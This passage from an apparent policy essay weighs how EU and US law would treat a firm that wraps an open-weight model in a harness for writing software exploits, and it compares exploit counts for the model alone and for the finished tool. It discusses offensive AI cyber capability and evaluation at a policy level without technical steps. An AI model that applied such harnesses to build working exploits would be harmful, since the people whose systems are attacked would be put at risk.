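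But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If a thief uses the tool to shut down a chain of cinemas, the chain can't use the directive to recover its lost ticket sales. A customer whose home computer the thief wiped might have a claim if she could show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An exploit tool that works as advertised may not be defective. If a court found that it was, the firm couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the thief. The risk of a claim gives the firm a reason to test its tool, but the directive doesn't require testing.

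| EU rule | What would bring the firm under it | What the firm would owe | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Significantly modifying the model, as a guide with over a third of its training computation | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Rebranding or modifying a high-risk system, or making a system high-risk | The duties of a high-risk provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
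| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(5) | Selling the tool as a product | Check that parts don't weaken the tool's own security | 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 8 | Making the tool or substantially modifying a product | Compensate individuals if a defect harms them | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |

### American state laws

The state laws on frontier AI wouldn't cover the firm either if it moved to San Francisco, because a firm that downloads a model and writes a harness hasn't trained a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Its fullest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also targets the developers of the largest models.

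California came closer with SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered copies of a large model that someone had combined with other software, which would include a model in a harness. But it put the duty to take reasonable care on the model's original developer. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, objects that such duties most burden open-weight developers, who can neither see nor control what others do with their models. In the Rotterdam case, such a duty would have made Z.ai answerable for a harness it didn't know existed.

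### A duty that follows control

Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. They borrow the term "accountability horizon" from Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who observed that each company in an AI supply chain can see little beyond its immediate partners. Z.ai doesn't know about the Rotterdam harness, and the scanners' developers don't know which model will read their output. Only the firm has seen all the parts working together. In the planted-flaw experiment, too, the people who built the pipeline were the ones who could have known that the model contributed almost nothing to the result.

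Schnurr similarly argues in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that responsibility should follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". He is writing about high-risk systems, so his argument supports the principle but doesn't settle whether it should extend to exploit tools.

Riegler and colleagues propose a duty to measure honestly. It would bind those who report or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators, companies that build models into systems, and people who test products before buying them. It wouldn't forbid anyone to build or sell a harness, and it leaves lawmakers to decide who pays when one causes harm. The Rotterdam firm would have to report 40 exploits for the complete tool and 8 for the model in a plain harness, along with the budget and number of attempts. An official considering action against GLM-5.3 would then know not to attribute all 40 to the model.

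A firm can avoid a duty tied to figures by never producing any, so lawmakers could require a test before sale. It is harder to decide how much the firm should be expected to foresee. If a customer plugs next year's open-weight model into the harness, the score might rise from 40 to 70 without any further work by the firm. Lawmakers could reasonably require the firm to repeat its test whenever it supplies or recommends a new model, and hold customers responsible for models they choose themselves.

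### Objections to the duty

The firm is probably a provider of an AI system, as the Act's treatment of own use suggests, but of a kind with few duties. Some lawyers would say that this status and Article 25, which deals with people who change systems, mean existing law already covers the firm. But Riegler and colleagues say Article 25's rule on substantial modification assumes a high-risk system already on the market, whereas the firm started from a general-purpose model. The duties on companies that build on such models mostly concern sharing information. The Commission might still interpret the rules more broadly through guidance. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, the EU's AI Office was drafting guidelines in June on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Guidance could clarify who counts as a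 provider, but it can't easily add a duty to test for hacking ability, which the Act doesn't contain.

Criminals will not comply with the duty. Riegler and colleagues accept this and say that access restrictions are still necessary for them. Against criminals, the duty could help only indirectly, by giving governments and buyers better numbers to act on. It could also do harm, since a public table of harness scores would show attackers which harness to download. Firms could reduce that risk by giving detailed results only to a regulator and vetted buyers.

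The objection about volunteers is more serious. Volunteers write many harnesses, and a legal duty to test might persuade them to stop publishing. A volunteer might be able to afford ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack with GLM-5.2, which would cost about $460, but Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on its Firefox work. EU law has mostly exempted such people. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says that those who publish free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, should not have duties along the AI supply chain, and only encourages them to document their work. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive both exclude non-commercial open-source software.

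Lawmakers could treat harnesses in the same way and make the company that sells the finished tool test the volunteers' parts along with its own. They could also have a public institute test popular free harnesses once for everyone. The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024), part of the Cyber Resilience Act, offers a model for this by letting the Commission set up voluntary programmes for checking open-source software. But nobody would still be obliged to assess a free harness that no company sells, which is the kind a criminal is most likely to use. The exemption might also cover a company that gives its harness away without making money from it.

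### Regulating a capability instead of a model

De Gregorio proposes that regulators start from what AI can do, regardless of who built it. They would control specific high-risk capabilities, such as consistent success at writing exploits for critical flaws, and leave the rest of a model unrestricted. They would test models rigorously and adjust computing-power thresholds according to the results, because those thresholds can catch harmless models and miss efficient, dangerous ones. GLM-5.3 may turn out to be one of the dangerous models that the thresholds miss.

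A rule like this could cover the Rotterdam firm without a new legal category for harness builders. Suppose it applied to any system that could exploit at least 20 of the 100 test flaws. GLM-5.3 in a plain harness exploits 8, so it would fall below the threshold. The finished tool exploits 40, so the firm might have to vet its customers. De Gregorio applies the idea mainly to models. He suggests that developers publish most of a model but keep the components useful for hacking behind identity checks, which he concedes is technically challenging. This approach would run into the same problems as filtering hacking out of the training data.

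More broadly, he advises concentrating regulation on how organisations use AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Such rules would cover a hospital that buys the tool and runs it carelessly, but they might not cover the firm that built it. The paper offers no new measurements. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, but a model can score well on such a test without being able to write a working exploit.

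Regulators would therefore need a practical test of complete systems, with a fixed budget and number of attempts. They would also have to keep checking free alternatives, because if a free harness got GLM-5.3 to 40, there would be little reason to make the Rotterdam firm vet its customers.
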